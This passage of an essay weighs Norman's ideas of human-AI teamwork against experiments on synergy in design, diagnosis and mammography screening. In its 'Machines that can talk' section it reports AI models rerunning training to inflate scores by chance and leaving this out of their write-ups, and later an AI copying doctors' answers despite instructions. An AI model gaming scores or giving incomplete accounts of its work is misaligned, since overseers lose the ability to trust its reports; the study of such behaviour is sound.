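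Sellen and Horvitz look for a middle position in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*. Abigail Sellen is a former student of Norman's, and the essay retells the China Airlines dive. Their co-pilot converses, works toward shared goals and helps watch for trouble, but the human pilot makes the critical decisions and bears final responsibility. This is close to Norman's assistant. The arrangement also carries a risk seen in cockpits, where junior officers have sometimes failed to challenge a captain making a fatal mistake. An AI co-pilot may have to take orders, but it should object to bad ones. Norman thought the Cape Cod crew would have done better as "equal members of the operation".

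Leaving a person in charge doesn't settle who is to blame. The China Airlines captain was formally in charge while the autopilot masked the failing engine. It would be unfair to hold him fully responsible for a failure that the equipment gave him little chance to notice. Norman's argument implies that much of the blame belongs to the designers. They are people too, so Shneiderman can accept this without giving up his principle.

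### Machines that can talk

Norman's first officer needed only to say a sentence, and AI models can now produce any number of sentences. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), published in October by the research group Epoch AI, offers evidence on whether they produce the right ones. Owen and Bye gave two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a better way of improving a model after its initial training. They judged the results against a recent human invention that neither model had seen.

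Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques, and Fable achieved nothing useful. Both then repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make their methods look better. Their transcripts show that both had recognized this would inflate their scores. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", that is, for saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Fable mentioned the reruns only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

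Although the new methods did little, the write-ups also described them in detail and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye judged that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue". The same could be said of the Royal Majesty's display, which included the letters "DR".

The models failed Norman's conditions, but not in the way he anticipated. He thought that machines could not speak up because they could not monitor themselves. These models accurately described what they were doing as they worked, but the description did not reach the people who needed it. A single research task can't show how often this happens, and Owen and Bye could not tell whether the cause was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. The models were also working alone toward a score, with no colleague to check on their progress midway. Still, a teammate that privately noted a problem and then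 reported that the work was going well would be worse than a machine that reported nothing.

Norman advised Product Powwow to verify, and suggested that a system might check its own statements before giving them out. Self-checking would catch an invented reference but would help less with omissions, because a report can mislead even when every statement in it passes the check. The transcripts were more useful for finding omissions, since they let researchers compare what the models did with what the models reported. Shneiderman recommends this kind of audit trail for tools, and for now a would-be teammate needs one too.

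## Whether people and AI together do better than either alone

Norman's case for teamwork depends on his claim that a person and a tool together are "far superior to either one alone". Experiments can test this claim, but it can be read in two ways.

The claim that people and machines do better together can mean just that a person does better with a machine than without it. In the stronger version, which researchers call synergy, the pair also does better than the machine alone. The two versions can't be told apart with a calculator, because it solves nothing until somebody decides what to type. The difference matters once a machine can do the whole task without help.

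Suppose a doctor and a diagnostic program look at the same 100 patients. The doctor diagnoses 60 correctly and the program 80. Both are right on 50 patients, only the doctor on 10, only the program on 30, and neither on 10. The doctor now sees the program's answers and makes the final decision. In the 40 cases where only one of them is right, the doctor must choose which answer to accept. A doctor who chooses no better than a coin toss will get 20 of these right, for a total of 70, which is better than the doctor's 60 but worse than the program's 80. To beat the program, the doctor must choose correctly in more than 30 of the 40 cases, because always accepting the program's answer already gets 30 right.

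Norman's phrase "either one alone" fits the stronger reading, and so does his advice against replacing people in skilled work. A company with these results would get more correct diagnoses by replacing the doctor with the AI.

### What the experiments found

The main test is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, which pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments yielded 370 comparisons, which Vaccaro and colleagues expressed in standard deviations so that they could combine accuracy on one task with quality ratings on another.

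On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large effect. But they did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). As of 2024, then, the evidence supported the weaker reading of Norman's claim, that people do better with AI than without it, but contradicted the stronger reading, that the two together do better than either alone.

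The average combines gains and losses. When people were better than the AI at a task, the pair beat people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

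They illustrate this with earlier experiments that used the same screen layout, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. People identifying birds in photographs were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which is synergy because the combination beat both. Part of the reason may be that ignoring the AI lowers the result below what the AI would achieve alone when the person is less accurate than it is, but does no harm when the person is more accurate.

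The kind of task mattered as well. The pair fell 0.27 short of the better of the two when people chose among fixed options, but came out 0.19 ahead when they created something, such as a text or an image. That gain comes from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, though the difference between deciding and creating was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work combines an idea, which may need a person, with a lot of routine filling-in that AI does well.

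The analysis included only experiments that reported how the AI did alone. This excluded tools that can't do the task without a person, such as Norman's calculator, so the results don't count against them. The results apply to machines that could replace the person, which were the kind that worried Norman.

The same researchers updated this work in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to search the literature, choose the studies and extract the numbers. The update covers only generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. By October 26, 2026, it included 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. They fell short of the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 once the researchers removed outlying experiments. The margins of error in the earlier and updated analyses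 overlap, so the results do not show that pairs are getting worse.

Automating the analysis could have introduced mistakes, and Vaccaro and colleagues describe their checks, on 30 papers at each stage, as small. When a model from a different family rechecked decisions about which papers to keep, it gave the same answer for 90% of the abstracts and 83% of the full papers. It found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in another 30 papers. The matching result from 2024, which people compiled by hand, is a better reason for confidence in the finding.

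Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. The rest can show whether AI helps people, but not whether people help the AI.

### Generative design and new products

Norman's example of teamwork was a design program that adjusts its proposals to an engineer's reactions. He said that Dreamcatcher, an experimental system from the software company Autodesk, already worked in a similar way. The program works from goals and limits, which might cover size, weight, strength and how much heat the product must shed. If none of the proposals will do, the engineer changes the goals or adds restrictions to get more useful ones.

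Norman quoted Autodesk as evidence that the method works. The company said the software generates thousands of options, including many "that you'd never think of on your own". But Autodesk was describing its own product, and a large number of options doesn't prove that the resulting design is good. Autodesk later built generative design into its commercial software, but that doesn't prove the method works either.

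Because the software can't start without goals, a proper test couldn't leave people out entirely. One group of designers could set the goals, leave, and take whichever design the software ranked highest. Another group could stay and steer the software. If the second group's products were better, that would suggest that the back-and-forth Norman called collaboration helps.

The closest evidence about proposing and judging comes from a field experiment at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, which Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) report in *The Cybernetic Teammate*. Staff spent a day developing ideas for real problems in their own business units, such as baby care and grooming. The researchers randomly assigned them (791 professionals in the journal version) to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on the language model GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research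 and development and one from the commercial side. Expert judges rated the proposals without knowing how people had produced them.

| How people worked | Quality compared with one person without AI, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Two people without AI | +0.24 |
| One person with AI | +0.37 |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 |

AI therefore helped a lone worker at least as much as a human colleague did. It also supplied some of the knowledge a colleague would have brought. Without AI, technical staff working alone proposed technical ideas and commercial staff proposed commercial ones, but with AI this difference disappeared. Adding AI to a pair helped less, and the gain over pairs without it was small enough to be due to chance. Pairs with AI still produced more of the best work, with about 15% of their proposals ranking in the top tenth, against 6% for people working alone without AI.

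The results for judgment fit Norman's view less well. Everyone had to come up with five ideas and choose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, while people with AI did so about 37% of the time. The people with AI still came out ahead because their ideas were good enough to make up for the worse choices. But in Norman's division of labor the machine proposes and the person judges, and here people judged worse when a machine had helped propose the ideas. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the AI may have flattered people about their first ideas, or that people may have understood ideas less deeply when they had not worked them out themselves.

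The experiment had no condition in which AI worked alone, so it supports only the weaker reading. This matters because many participants kept more than three-quarters of the AI's sentences in their final proposals. Some may have thought hard about their instructions to the AI and checked its answers carefully, while others may have added little. Measuring what they added would require comparing their proposals with ones the AI wrote alone.

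### Doctors with AI

Norman expected the same approach to spread to diagnosis. He argued that there was now too much data on patients' genes, gut bacteria and surroundings for a physician to analyze without help. Trials of language models have mostly used written cases, which are simpler than such data, but many include the missing comparison with AI alone.

An early trial found no clear benefit from giving doctors a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the 2024 study, by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 physicians worked through up to six cases in an hour. The median score was 76% for those with the model and 74% for those without, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

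Later trials have found that AI does help doctors. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists, diagnosed difficult cases that included images and test results. Doctors without AI named the correct diagnosis among their top three 37.2% of the time, compared with 57.5% for doctors with AI and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

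In the trial, doctors in the AI group answered first and then saw the AI's suggestion. In 178 cases the doctor was wrong and the AI was right, and doctors corrected only 85 of these answers. Bad suggestions changed only one of 69 correct first answers to a wrong one. The doctors missed most of the gain they could have had because they trusted the AI too little, whereas people who study automation often worry that users will trust a machine too much.

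A wider review by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, had less clear results. They found only ten peer-reviewed studies up to June 2025. The few they could pool left great uncertainty about how much AI would help in practice, and doctors with AI did not always do better than AI alone.

The best evidence for synergy in diagnosis comes from a different arrangement, in which people and AI answer separately and their answers are pooled. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses that people and AI models made for some 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined both were more accurate than groups of either kind, because people and machines made different mistakes that tended to cancel out. This supports Norman's premise that the two have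 different strengths, but it isn't much like the teamwork he describes, because it needs no back-and-forth and the doctor doesn't have to decide whom to believe.

Written cases probably favor the AI, because somebody has already examined the patient, ordered the tests and left out most of what doesn't matter. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review in which language models beat people in only a third of direct comparisons, and less often as the tasks became more realistic and the doctors more experienced. If AI alone does worse on a real ward than on written cases, a doctor and AI working together have a better chance of doing better than either alone. But AI models have improved quickly, which may reduce that chance.

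### When the work is redesigned

Norman has a good reply to most of this evidence. He asked companies to redefine jobs around the pair, whereas most of these experiments gave people an AI and left the job as it was. In the 2024 meta-analysis, only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of the task to person and machine in advance. Those three showed a gain of 0.22 over the better of person or machine alone, but this is based on just four comparisons, and the true effect could easily be zero.

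The 2026 update gives Norman some support. Experiments that divided the work between people and AI came closer to synergy, or achieved more of it, than those that didn't. Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory. They tested many features of the experiments without adjusting for the number of tests, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways.

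People may also need time to learn how to work with a particular machine. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyzed all 74 papers behind the 2024 result and found that most experiments gave participants no way to learn, such as feedback on whether their answers were right. Those that did showed better results, though the evidence is tentative. The AI's explanations were associated with synergy when people also got this feedback, and with losses when they did not. This may be because people struggle to judge a plausible explanation if they never find out whether the answer was correct. An employee who uses the same tool for a year would normally get some feedback, so short experiments may underestimate how well people and AI work together.

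The most direct test of redesign reused the cases and scoring from the 2024 trial. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues instructed a version of GPT-4 to act as a collaborator and tested it with 70 physicians. Doctor and AI each assessed the case. The AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed, criticized both sets of diagnoses and invited discussion. Doctors scored 75% without AI, 82% when the AI gave its opinion second and 85% when it went first.

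Doctors without AI scored about the same in both trials, and so did the AI alone, so Everett and colleagues credit the improvement to the new way of working. They may be right, but their doctors also had more experience with generative AI. Only 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. Doctors working with the AI still did not beat the AI alone, which averaged 87%. The difference between the AI and either group of doctors was small enough to be chance, so the redesign closed most of the gap without producing synergy.

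In the trial, Everett and colleagues told the AI to ignore the doctor's answers while forming its own opinion, but it didn't always do so. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, but only 3% of the time when the AI went first. The AI presumably copied some of the doctor's answers. Because an AI that copies a doctor's mistakes can't correct them, designers need to consider which of the two should answer first.

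Breast cancer screening offers a larger example, with real patients. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a Swedish trial. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI (HealthDay, 2026). Two radiologists normally read every scan. According to Lund University, software in the AI group scored each scan for risk and used the score to assign it to one or two radiologists. It also marked suspicious areas for them to examine.

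Screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for two radiologists without it, according to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women, and radiologists had fewer scans to read with AI support. This is close to what Norman meant by redefining a job. Radiologists gave up a second look at most of the scans that seemed safe, and the software directed their attention to the others. But this reverses one of his preferences, because the software determines how much human attention each case gets.

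The trial did not test AI alone, so it can't show whether radiologists and AI together do better than either alone. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* cites a meta-analysis in which AI alone matched a single radiologist, but the evidence came mainly from past scans or from collections chosen to include many cancers. For a screening service that must have a radiologist read every scan, the comparison with radiologists alone is more useful. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise accept a comparison with people alone for work that cannot be fully automated for legal, ethical or safety reasons. They add that a person who catches rare but very serious errors may be worth keeping even if the AI is more accurate on average.
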